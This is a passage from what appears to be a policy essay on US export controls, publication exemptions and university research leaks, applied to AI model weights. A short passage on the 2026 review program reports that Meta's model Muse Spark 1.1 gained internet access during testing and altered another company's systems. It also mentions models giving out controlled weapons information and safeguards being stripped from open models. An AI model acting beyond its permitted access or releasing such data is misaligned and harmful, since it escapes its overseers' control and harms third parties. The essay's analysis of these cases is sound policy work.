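The distinction also did poorly in court. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. That September the court withdrew the decision to let a larger panel rehear the case, so it never became binding precedent.

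The ruling that survived, *Junger v. Daley*, came from a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a license, but would need one for an electronic version containing the programs. In April 2000, the appeals court for his region held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". The court also said the government could still regulate what the code does if it had a good enough reason.

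By then the government had mostly stopped requiring licenses to publish encryption source code. Under rules of 14 January 2000, anyone could post publicly available encryption source code without a license if they sent the Commerce Department a copy or the web address. In 2021 BIS dropped this notification requirement for standard encryption methods.

The government eventually accepted the publication test for encryption, after three years of refusing to apply it to that one technology. Its case for the restriction was weak. Foreign programmers were writing equally good encryption, American companies were losing sales, and most people who downloaded the software used it to protect themselves. Unlike encryption software such as Snuffle, a model that finds software flaws helps attackers break into systems at least as directly as it helps defenders protect them.

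Weights differ from code in another way, which makes them easier to regulate. The encryption rule failed because a few volunteers with a scanner could turn the free version (the book) into the controlled version (the program). Nobody can turn a paper about a model into the model that way. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which would fill 671 million pages at a thousand numbers to a page. DeepSeek's paper on how it built the model runs to about fifty. Someone who has read the paper still needs data, skill and about 2.8 million hours of chip time, or roughly two thousand advanced chips running for two months. DeepSeek put the cost of that chip time at $5.6 million, which any government could afford, so the paper isn't harmless. But it is clearly different from the model, and nobody could use a scanner to get around a law that left the paper free and required a license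 for the weights.

### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agree on common export control lists, added an entry on "intrusion software", meaning programs that slip past a computer's defenses and then take data or seize control. Britain and France wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. The entry listed the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

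Each member country then has to write its own rule. On 20 May 2015, BIS proposed a rule that would have required a license for every destination except Canada. BIS would have denied licenses by default for products that used zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Published information stayed outside the controls, as usual.

This absurdly favored publishing a software flaw over reporting it privately. If a researcher in Texas found a serious flaw in a German company's software, she could put a program demonstrating it on a public website without a license, where criminals could use it the same afternoon. But she might need a license to send the technical details privately to the company so that it could fix the flaw. Security researchers consider the private report the responsible choice, and many companies pay for such reports. Google warned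 that it would need thousands of licenses, perhaps tens of thousands, because its own engineers in different countries discuss such details every day.

The proposal drew more than 260 comments, nearly all hostile. By the end of July the Commerce Department had said it would withdraw the proposal and write another. In 2016 the United States asked the other Wassenaar countries for changes, and in December 2017 they agreed to exempt two activities from the technology controls. One was vulnerability disclosure, which means telling someone about a flaw so that they can fix it or arrange a fix. The other was sharing information in response to a security incident.

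BIS published a working American rule in October 2021, eight years after the original agreement, and it took effect in March 2022. Its license exception for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports lets companies send most of these products to most countries. The exception restricts sales to governments in countries that worry the United States. It doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that the customer will break into systems without the owner's permission.

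For these cases, the 2017 fix replaced intent to publish with a test of who was receiving the information and what they would do with it. AI companies need something similar. The foreign biosecurity testers described by Bloomfield and colleagues are in much the same position as the German software company, since their test results are useful to a few people, dangerous to publish, and subject to license requirements because nobody intends to publish them. If an exemption covers only publication, the testing company cannot legally share its results privately without waiting for a license.

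The comparison with software flaws stops holding after publication. Once a software maker has repaired a flaw, the published attack is useless against everyone who installs the update, so researchers can report first and publish later. Özcan and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall a released model, so nobody can repair it in this way. The closest equivalent is to let defenders use the model before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mozilla. This helps with software flaws the model finds in time, but it doesn't help against pathogens.

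### The bird flu paper

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever passed from person to person. In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, altered the virus until it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. He submitted a paper on the work to the American journal *Science*. The US government had paid for the research, and in December one of its advisory boards recommended that he leave out the details that would let others repeat it. The following March the board reviewed a revised version and voted in favor of publishing it.

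The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export license to send the revised manuscript to *Science*, because the European Union's export rules cover technology for producing dangerous pathogens. He threatened to send it without one, then applied under protest. The government granted the license on 27 April 2012, and *Science* published the paper on 22 June.

Fouchier's employer, Erasmus, kept fighting the license requirement in court. The European rules exempt information already in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they define as work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". Neither exemption depends on a plan to publish. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem agreed with the government that Fouchier's research had a practical aim and went beyond what was already public. In July 2015 an appeals court set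 the judgment aside because Erasmus already had its license and had nothing more to gain from the case, so Dutch courts have never finally settled whether the license was necessary.

Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done similar experiments, and *Nature* published his paper in May 2012. The same advisory board had reviewed his work, but unlike the virologists in Rotterdam, he needed no export license, because the EAR treats a manuscript submitted to a journal as already published.

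The European test gave a government the chance to review a dangerous result before publication, which the American test never does. It is less clear how useful that chance was. Fouchier had already described the main finding at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so refusing the license would have withheld the method but not the finding. Officials approved the paper within weeks.

For AI, a test based on practical aims would be worse than one based on publication. Almost all machine learning research aims to make something work better, including most research on safety. If courts read the European exemption as strictly as the Haarlem court did, it would exclude the ordinary work of computer science departments but cover a purely theoretical result that made dangerous models cheap to train.

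The case for printing Fouchier's paper in full doesn't apply to model weights either. Readers of the paper still needed a high-security laboratory and years of training to do harm with it, and nobody suggested giving away the virus. Public health officials needed the details to watch for the same mutations in wild birds. Defenders who want to use an AI model don't need its weights to be public, because the developer can give them hosted access.

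### The weights rule of January 2025

BIS announced its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework created control list entry 4E091, which covered the weights of closed (unpublished) models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), exporters would need a license for every country, and BIS would presume denial of every application.

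A license exception let companies headquartered in the United States or eighteen allied countries, including Canada, Britain and Japan, receive the weights without applying for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also extended the control to weights that foreign companies produced outside the United States using American technology, which in practice meant advanced chips.

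But BIS required no license for open-weight models. Poland wasn't on the list of eighteen countries, so an American company would have needed a license that BIS intended to refuse to give a Warsaw university even one copy of a controlled model, on a locked server and under a contract forbidding further sharing. If the company had posted the same weights on the internet, both the university and the North Korean government could have downloaded them.

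BIS knew this. It justified the control on closed weights partly by warning that a thief could copy weights and send them "anywhere in the world instantaneously". Published weights can spread just as quickly. BIS defended leaving them uncontrolled by arguing that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks. It cited a July 2024 report from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency. The report credited open weights with spreading control of the AI market beyond a few large companies and letting people use models without handing over their data, but it also warned of misuse and failures of oversight.

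Exempting published models above the training-compute threshold conceded little in January 2025, because few if any such models existed. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, among the largest open models at the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than two fifths of the threshold.

BIS also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to steal them. That was sensible, but it tied the control to the progress of open models. Each time a developer published a stronger open model, more closed models would have become exempt, so a company could have escaped the rule for its second-best model by waiting for someone else to publish a better one.

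Nobody found out whether any of this worked, because BIS abandoned the rule in May 2025, the month exporters were due to start complying. The entry stayed in the regulations until its formal rescission in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty in the meantime about whether parts of the wider rule still applied. BIS explained at length in the new rule why it was tightening controls on chips, but it has not replaced the entry for weights.

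In *AI Export Controls*, Cremean (2025) found that American controls on AI software had been few, narrow and confined to niche closed-weight products, and argued that broader controls would mostly be ineffective.

### What counts as a published model

Section 734.7 requires that software be available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". That rule is easy to apply to a journal article, but AI developers release the parts of a system separately and on varying terms. A company may publish the weights but not the training data, or the code but not the weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that each component of an AI system has its own spectrum of openness.

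Meta's license for Llama 3.1 lets anyone download the model and pass it on, but companies whose products have more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission, and military uses are forbidden. The model probably counts as published, because the export rule concerns limits on spreading software and these are mostly limits on using it. If a developer instead required each downloader to register and promise not to share the file, the weights would presumably fall back under control, even though fewer and better-known people would have them. Developers therefore have an incentive to drop such safeguards.

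### The same exemption in 2026

The Trump administration has arrived at a similar exemption in a different way. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary program for reviewing the risks of new AI models. It didn't publish the terms, but Tech Brew reported, based on a leak, that the program doesn't cover open-weight models. Tech Brew suggested that officials may want more American open-weight models to compete with China's.

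MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, illustrates this with Meta's models. During cybersecurity testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 gained internet access because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to release the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. On the reported terms, that decision alone would exempt 1.2 from the review.

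If anyone can strip out an open model's safeguards in minutes, reviewers should test the model without them, and they would learn a good deal about whether anyone ought to publish it. Critics often argue instead that this makes review pointless. MacCarthy answers that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, for example by further training, and that this is no reason to leave them out to begin with. This comparison is imperfect because a closed developer can watch for such attempts and cut the customer off.

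The harder objection is that the government can't enforce a refusal. MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, a journalist who covers AI, who says that copies spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would bind only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy responds that most people get weights from a hosting site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law reaches all of those companies. He compares the result to other things that governments have driven onto the dark web but not eliminated.

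He is probably right that this would keep a dangerous model away from ordinary companies and careless users. It wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service or a competent criminal gang, who need to download the model only once. That suggests focusing on the period before publication, which is also when Khawam thinks export controls can work.

For papers and methods, intent to publish remains a reasonable test, with some exceptions for private disclosures that do more good than public ones. For the weights of the most dangerous models, it gives the wrong result, and the natural fix is to reverse it so that a plan to publish triggers the review. The State Department has long maintained that people need approval before putting weapons data into the public domain. In June 2015 it proposed saying so explicitly in its rules, but it received thousands of objections, many from gun owners, and didn't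 adopt the wording. A similar rule for weights would also be challenged in court.

### Whether weights are speech

The government has long had constitutional doubts about licensing publication. In 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the weapons export rules to license public research on cryptography would violate the First Amendment. Exempting published information avoids this problem, which is one reason the exemption is so broad.

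Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the encryption cases don't protect model weights. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, whereas weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. The judges in *Junger* gave this argument some support, perhaps unintentionally, when they compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate with one another. No group of experts reads weights in that way. Researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, much as a biologist studies a cell, but nobody wrote the weights as a message to them.

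The opposing view focuses on what the weights produce. Paradis argued in Lawfare in July 2024 that language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. On that view, a court should apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. The government must show a compelling interest and prove that no less restrictive measure would serve it.

TechFreedom's *AI + 1A* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from two established doctrines. One is the public's right to receive information, whatever its source. The other is editorial control, which the Supreme Court recently discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about social media. On this argument, a company that chooses its training data and decides what its model should refuse is making the same kind of choice as an editor.

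The argument from outputs has a gap, because it can be hard to say whose speech an output is. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT telling a user that Paul is the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. The article accepts that weights may still have some constitutional protection.

Even if the outputs are speech, it doesn't follow that the weights are. A printing press produces nothing but speech, and the government can still regulate the chemicals in its ink. (It can't use the ink rules to punish a newspaper, and a court would want to know whether officials were going after a model's abilities or its opinions.)

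A court could also call weights speech and uphold the control anyway. In 2001 another federal appeals court considered a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs, which the hacker magazine *2600* had posted on its website. The judges agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did and not any ideas it conveyed. They applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial government interest and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than it needs to. The interest in controlling models that can help someone make a biological weapon would be far stronger than the film studios' interest was.

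*Junger* pointed to the same standard, which seems the most likely one for weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on the litigation risks of AI licensing, goes further in the government's favor, concluding that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. But Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

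Vagle wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections, and a law that has them stands a better chance whichever view the courts adopt. For example, a developer that plans to release the weights of a model above some threshold might have to tell the government and hand over a copy for testing. The government would have a fixed period, say thirty days, to test it. If the government did nothing in that time, the developer could publish. If the government objected, it would have to go to court itself and prove that the model is dangerous, and the judge would have to decide quickly.

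This arrangement would fix a major flaw in the encryption rules, which let an agency block a release by ignoring the application. It would also force officials to say what harm they fear. They could use a computation threshold to choose which models to review, but they would need evidence about a particular model to block its release.

But the procedure comes from *Freedman*, the film censorship case, and mistakes about films do little harm. When a censor makes one, a film opens late or some people see something unpleasant. A judge who wrongly allows the release of dangerous weights can't undo it. Thirty days may also be too short to discover what a model can do, especially since a user can train it further afterward.

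At least one American judge has relaxed the protection for speech in such a case. The judge blocked *The Progressive* from publishing its hydrogen bomb article for about six months, writing that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear war. The government then dropped the case, and no higher court reviewed the order. The order remains the closest precedent for stopping a publication because it might help someone kill a great many people, but it concerned an article, which is much more plainly speech than a file of 671 billion numbers.

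If algorithms are protected speech but weights are not, the restrictions in MIRI's draft treaty would be much harder to defend in court than a license requirement for weights. A professor who explains a cheaper way to train a model is plainly expressing an idea. The government might be able to stop her from posting the trained model, but to stop her from teaching the method, it would have to satisfy strict scrutiny with evidence about a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

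## How research exemptions leak

Besides being published, research leaves laboratories when students graduate and go home, professors travel with laptops, universities mail samples to colleagues abroad, and, occasionally, someone steals a file. Critics of research exemptions tend to use "leakage" for two very different things: breaches, in which someone passes on material the exemption never covered, and cases where everyone follows the rules but a rival still benefits. For example, a Chinese student who learns chip design in an open research group and then takes a job in Shenzhen has done nothing illegal, and neither has her professor.

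Better enforcement can reduce breaches, but only a narrower exemption can reduce the legal flow, and narrowing it would stop things its drafters wanted to allow. Arguments about leaks often go wrong by treating a breach as evidence about the legal flow, or the reverse.

### A professor, two students and a drone

*USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit, recounts the best-known breach at an American university. John Reece Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville and specialized in plasma, a gas energetic enough to conduct electricity. He also owned a minority share of Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company where his former student Daniel Sherman was a principal. In 2004 the company won an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, devices that would help steer small military drones, and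 Roth joined the project as a consultant.

The Air Force paid from a budget category that Roth knew usually brings export controls. For the second phase, which involved testing the actuators in a wind tunnel and on a non-military aircraft, he signed a subcontract acknowledging that the controls applied. The contract also barred foreign nationals from the project.

Roth nevertheless proposed to bring in two of his graduate students, one American and one Chinese. Sherman objected, so they agreed that the American would handle the controlled data at the company while the Chinese student worked at the university without it. This informal version of a technology control plan failed. The Chinese student got the company's weekly reports and worked with the Force Stand, a test rig the team had built for the project. An Iranian student also had access to the rig, and Roth wanted him to take over when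 the Chinese student graduated.

Sherman objected again, and Roth went to the university administration for support. He told the university's export control officer that the project was military but that its subject was already public. She concluded that the data was controlled, and the Chinese student left the project. She also warned Roth not to take anything from the second phase on his upcoming lecture trip to China.

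In May 2006 Roth flew to China with a printed weekly report, a flash drive of project reports, and a laptop containing a proposal to the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The proposal included controlled information from Boeing, and all but one of its pages carried an export control warning. While there, he also had a Chinese student send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

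In September 2008 a jury convicted him on all counts: one of conspiracy, fifteen of exporting defense articles and services without a license, and one of wire fraud. The fraud consisted of depriving the university of his honest services, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. The appeals court upheld the convictions in January 2011, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, according to JD Supra. He left prison in February 2015. In *University professor is Arms Control Act violator*, Kidwell, the historian of the Air Force office that helped investigate the case, calls his conviction the first ever for a deemed export.

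### Why the exemption did not save Roth

The fundamental research exclusion in the EAR did not apply, because the Air Force wanted the actuators for military drones and the data therefore fell under the State Department's arms export rules. Those rules exempt information in the public domain, including university research whose results researchers ordinarily publish. But the exemption doesn't apply when government funding comes with specific limits on who may see the results, and Roth had agreed to such limits. He would have failed the EAR's test for the same reason. The test rig could not have qualified under either set of rules, because both research exemptions cover only information.

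Roth was partly right that the subject was public, since he and Sherman had published a paper on using plasma devices to affect airflow. But the measurements from the Air Force tests were not public.

On appeal, Roth also argued that the project was too early to count as military because its second phase would use only commercially available aircraft. The court answered that the arms rules cover every stage of a project, from research onward, if the final aim is a military drone. An AI company's claim that its work was "only research" would fail under the arms rules.

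The court also held that prosecutors had to prove Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data was on the State Department's weapons list. Given the signed subcontract and the warning from his own university, his violation was hardly an innocent mistake. Even so, the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Export Controls and the "Deemed Export" Issue* (2011) described alarm among academics about the case and drew lessons for everyone who relies on foreign research assistants.

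It is unclear how much harm Roth did. No one opened the files on the laptop or the flash drive during the trip. The prosecution didn't have to show that any of the data reached a Chinese weapons program, and the appeals court mentioned no evidence that it had. That leaves two possible sources of harm: what the two students learned, and the paper that passed through the Chinese professor's email.

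### Samples, sensors and fruit flies

Roth's case is unusual because it mostly concerned data and people. The university cases that BIS has publicly settled mostly involve physical shipments, which the research exclusion has never covered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to University of Massachusetts at Lowell* (2013) concerned equipment for Pakistan's space agency. The agency had been on the Entity List since 1998 because of nuclear or missile work, and foreign organizations on that list need a license to receive American goods. The bureau's *Order Relating to Princeton University* (2021) concerned pathogen samples. The most recent settlement, described in the bureau's *BIS Settles Alleged Export Control Violations with Indiana University* (2024), concerned fruit flies.

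| University | What it sent without a license | Value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMass Lowell (2013) | An atmospheric testing device, antennas and cables, in two shipments to one Pakistani agency | $204,350 | $100,000, suspended for two years and then waived if there were no new violations |
| Princeton (2021) | 37 shipments of animal pathogen strains to research institutions in 15 countries | about $27,000 | $54,000 and two audits |
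| Indiana (2024) | Genetically modified fruit flies to 16 countries, leading to 42 alleged violations | under $600 | No fine, a suspended one-year ban on certain exports, and compulsory training |

The Lowell equipment wasn't on the control list, so the university could have sent it to most other customers without a license. The shipment was illegal because of who received it. Burns (2013) pointed out in *June 2013 COGR Meeting Thursday Afternoon Presentation* that joint research had led to a published article about the upper atmosphere over Karachi and Islamabad. So the university could freely share the findings with Pakistan, but not the equipment. BIS could have fined the university roughly $634,000 at the maximum rates of the time, but it imposed a much smaller penalty and suspended all of it.

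Princeton needed a license to ship its samples to any country, including Canada and Britain. The university told The Daily Princetonian that the shipments supported research funded by the US government, and that BIS would have licensed most if not all of them. This claim comes from the offender, but it is plausible because the destinations the newspaper named were all friendly countries.

Indiana's flies carried a gene for one part of the poison ricin, a gene scientists use to study how flies develop. Shipping them violated controls on biological weapons, but BIS accepted that the gene is not a toxin on its own and that the flies never endangered the public. According to JD Supra, the shipments were worth less than $600 in total.

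All three cases involved real violations that did little or no visible damage. Such limited damage may not keep penalties low in future. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that penalties are rising even as the government does less training and outreach.

### Borrowing a university's name

Wong (2025), a BIS special agent, told a university audience about a more serious case in Florida that involved no research. From at least July 2016 to May 2023, Pen Yu bought biochemicals from the supplier MilliporeSigma by pretending to belong to a biology laboratory at a large Florida university. He received more than $4.9 million in discounts and other benefits this way. A MilliporeSigma salesman helped him, and a university stockroom worker passed him the packages, which he shipped to China with false export documents. Yu and the salesman pleaded guilty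 to wire fraud conspiracy in 2024.

Any exemption for researchers gives other people a reason to pose as researchers. Yu's scheme ran for almost seven years and needed only a plausible address and two insiders. An exemption that let accredited universities receive frontier weights would attract impostors seeking much more than a discount, so regulators would have good reason to check individual applicants as well as their institutions.

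### Work that moves into a company

University research also leaks when it becomes a business. In May 2013 prosecutors charged three researchers at New York University's medical school with sharing non-public information about their work with Chinese companies, according to a list of cases kept by the University of Pittsburgh. A National Institutes of Health grant funded the work, which was on new MRI technology. These were only charges. Similarly, Ruopeng Liu, a Duke student, allegedly passed on proprietary invisibility-cloak research.

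The lawful version of this route is far more common. Professors start companies and universities license patents all the time, usually with the government's encouragement. Under the EAR, a decision to keep a result proprietary doesn't apply retroactively. If a group designs a chip in the open for two years and then forms a company, foreign students who worked on it keep everything they learned without anyone having broken a rule.

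The RAISE Act's original transfer clause covered the AI version of this route, in which a company takes over weights that an exempt university trained. There is no well-documented case at the frontier, probably because universities haven't trained any frontier models.

### Copies: the LLaMA leak

A single mistake can spread computer files to more countries than dozens of physical shipments. In another case on the University of Pittsburgh's list, Georgia Tech made a mistake with a server in 2009 that exposed restricted course material to internet users in 36 countries. Princeton's 37 shipments went to 15 countries.

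The AI equivalent came in 2023. On 24 February, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights. To share the weights with researchers without publishing them, Meta invited academics, government laboratories and others to apply, approved applicants case by case, and forbade commercial use. A week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. Copies spread faster than Meta could have them taken down, and Meta never publicly named the person responsible.

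Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had published software for running the models on a laptop, and a group at Stanford had spent less than $600 training the smallest one to follow instructions. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risks, and warned that criminals could use the models for fraud and malware.

Nobody has traced a major harm to the LLaMA leak, but that is only slightly reassuring because the model was weak by today's standards. Training the largest version took about 5 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold, and the public could already use ChatGPT. The leak is good evidence about how long a research-only release stays research-only, but poor evidence about what would happen if a really dangerous model's weights leaked.

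The upload broke Meta's license terms, which are a private agreement. The United States had no controls on model weights in 2023.

Meta responded by giving up on the middle option. In July 2023 it released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its terms, including most businesses. Other developers have mostly chosen either to publish their weights or to keep them private. Some still attach research-only licenses to weights that anyone can download, but such a license limits only what honest users do. Meta is now keeping Muse Spark 1.1 closed but plans to publish the weights of its successor.

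Özcan and colleagues, and others who favor vetted access, want to bring back something like the middle option that Meta abandoned, but their version would need to be much stricter. Meta let approved researchers put the files on their own machines and relied on a promise. It did not back that promise with the secured computers, access logs or inspections required of select agent laboratories.

### Unauthorized access to a restricted model

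LLaMA's access restrictions lasted a week before its weights leaked. Anthropic never shared the weights of Claude Mythos Preview, even with its chosen partners, who had only remote access. But according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, a small group of outsiders in a private online channel gained access on the day Anthropic announced the program.

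Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 23 April that the group had used the model continuously since then and still had access. It also reported that the group hadn't used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

As far as is documented, this leak reached one small group and caused no known harm. The case still undermines the idea that choosing partners carefully is enough, because vetting a company doesn't vet its contractors or their friends. But the group could only use the model and had no copy of it, so Anthropic could shut them out once it knew about them. Meta could never do that to the people who had downloaded LLaMA.

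### Controlled information in a model's answers

Remote access can leak controlled technical data as well as the model. Roth went to prison over technical data about military drones, and a chatbot may give comparable data to a stranger who asks for it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute and an expert on the arms export rules. They asked models from four leading US developers only straightforward questions about several categories of weapons, and every model gave information that the rules would probably control in at least one category. The testers didn't build anything to check the answers, so the tests are stronger evidence that models can release controlled information than that the information is dangerous.

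The article argues that the company running the model is the exporter, even if a user tricked it, because civil liability for export violations doesn't depend on intent. The exclusion for published information may not apply, because a model can combine scattered public facts into something no one has published, and an answer sent to one customer isn't a publication. If this is correct, companies may be making unlicensed exports every day on a scale no university could match, and nobody is counting them. At the time of the article, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance.

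The same analysis applies inside a company. Foreign engineers often use internal models that are stronger than the public ones and may have fewer safeguards, so a model's answer to one of them could be a deemed export. The article recommends an existing remedy, the technology control plan, which would include logging what staff ask the model and training them on the rules.

### Training a rival on a model's answers

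Distillation makes remote access closer to copying, because a rival can train its own model on the answers it collects. The rival never sees the weights and its copy is imperfect, but nobody can take the answers back. MacCarthy adds that the distilled model can lack the original's safety mechanisms.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists illicit distillation among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One of the distillation cases was the only misuse in the report that involved a model from Anthropic's strongest classes, Fable and Mythos.

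If each of the 16 million exchanges produced an answer of about a thousand tokens (word fragments), the total would be 16 billion tokens, roughly 0.1 percent of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used in the main training of DeepSeek-V3. Distillation on that scale can't replace ordinary training, but it can supply worked examples of reasoning and programming for the later stages, where developers use far less data and care much more about its quality.

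Anthropic has an interest in the accusation, since it competes with these companies and wants tighter controls on China. Its figures measure how much the rivals took, without measuring how much their models improved. MacCarthy reports that some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation. He also reports that Nvidia and a lobby group for smaller technology companies campaigned against the idea.

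Mass querying through fake accounts breaks a company's terms of service, but whether it breaks export law is much less clear, because nobody received the weights. The accounts belonged to supposed customers, so the querying did not rely on a research exemption, and Congress would not slow it by abolishing every exemption for university research.

### What the rules permit

Lawful flows of research are much larger than the known breaches. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found about 1,400 papers in two years that had Defense Department support and Chinese partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024) reports at least nine cases in ten years in which universities admitted releasing controlled technology to foreign employees or students. A paper and a violation aren't equally serious, and most of the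 papers were probably harmless. But lawful collaboration is the first place to look for how American research reaches China.

No one has shown that any of DeepSeek's American-trained researchers learned controlled technology without a license. They learned how to do research, which no export rule covers.

Published model weights are probably the largest lawful flow of AI technology, and they move in both directions. American startups make wide use of Chinese open models, as MacCarthy notes, while DeepSeek and others have learned from models that Meta published. A government that thinks this is a mistake has to change the rule, because prosecuting more professors won't stop lawful publication.

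### Why so few cases come to light

The known cases suggest that American universities rarely break export rules and do little damage when they do, but the record would look the same if they broke the rules often and nobody noticed.

BIS's note on self-disclosures lists at least 41 over the ten years. At least a dozen involved biological or chemical materials, and at least nine involved organizations on the Entity List. Six concerned missing export filings and undervalued goods, and three concerned bad records. If COGR's roughly 225 member institutions had made all of these disclosures, they would have averaged about one per institution every 55 years. Some of these institutions have thousands of foreign students and staff, so either they are very careful or many violations go unreported.

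Detection also depends on whether a violation leaves a record. A parcel has a shipping label and a customs form, so an auditor can find it years later, as probably happened with some of Princeton's samples, while a conversation at a whiteboard leaves no record. Deemed exports are presumably the easiest violation to commit in a university, yet the public settlements mostly involve parcels. BIS blamed the deemed export cases mostly on universities misunderstanding the rule, and a university that doesn't understand a rule won't notice that it has broken it. Even in Roth's case, the export control officer got involved only after Roth had asked the administration for help.

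Harm is even harder to detect, because a foreign weapons program that benefits from American data has good reason to keep quiet about it. One partnership with an American professor had lasted 12 years before the document describing how it had helped China catch up reached Congress. The documented harm from university breaches is small, but the documents would be a poor guide if the harm were large.

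### What changes when a model can be copied

Laboratory know-how leaks mainly through people. Roth's data would have been of limited use to someone who had never built an actuator, and shipping a sensor transfers only that sensor. Skill spreads slowly, through people who have practiced it, and it goes out of date. A country can tolerate some leakage of this kind, as the United States has since 1985.

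Model weights leak mainly through copied files rather than through what people remember. A foreign student who leaves a frontier laboratory may remember a great deal about how her colleagues trained the model, but she can't remember 671 billion numbers. If she can copy the file, whoever she gives it to can have the model working the same day. The deemed export rule sorts people by nationality, which is the wrong test for weights, because an American with permission to copy the file could leak it just as easily. The student's nationality matters more for training methods, but there the research exclusion already lets her learn almost anything the group plans to publish.

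Unauthorized access is an intermediate case. An intruder who can only use a model does harm until the developer ends the access. Distillation is worse because a rival keeps the model's answers and can train its own model on them, though each campaign captures only part of what the model can do. Shipments hardly matter for model weights, and transfer to a company matters mainly when the law exempts a model because of who trained it.

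Copying the weights leaves the least room for error, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of copies. Suppose each approved laboratory has a 1 percent chance of losing control of the weights in a given year, and that the laboratories' failures are independent. The chance that no laboratory loses control that year is about 90 percent with ten laboratories and about 37 percent with a hundred. A release from a registered pathogen laboratory is usually local, and the staff can contain it. A single release of weights onto the public internet would make them available to everyone, so a research exemption for the most dangerous models would be much safer if researchers used one well-guarded copy instead of each university keeping its own.

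## Who polices the line

Even if a dangerous model exists in only one well-guarded copy, someone needs to check on whoever is guarding it. Under export controls, universities mostly check themselves. A university decides whether its project counts as fundamental research without an advance ruling from BIS, which usually learns of the project only if the university asks a question, applies for a license or reports its own mistake.

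### How a university checks a grant

Large research universities employ an export control officer, and the job is broad. SCCE's *University Export Control Compliance Programs*, a presentation from an association of compliance professionals, lists research, contracts, shipping, travel, hiring foreign staff, hosting visitors and online teaching among the activities the rules affect.

Suppose a professor wins a Pentagon grant to build a better infrared sensor. The officer's review goes roughly like this:

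1. She reads the award for clauses that let the sponsor approve publications or keep foreign students off the project. Accepting one could take the results out of the fundamental research exclusion, so the university usually tries to negotiate it away before signing.
2. She asks what will come into the laboratory from outside, such as a supplier's confidential designs, and looks it up on the control list.
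3. She checks foreign partners and visitors against government lists, such as BIS's Entity List and the Treasury's list of sanctioned people.
4. If the project still involves something controlled, she applies for a license or writes a technology control plan.

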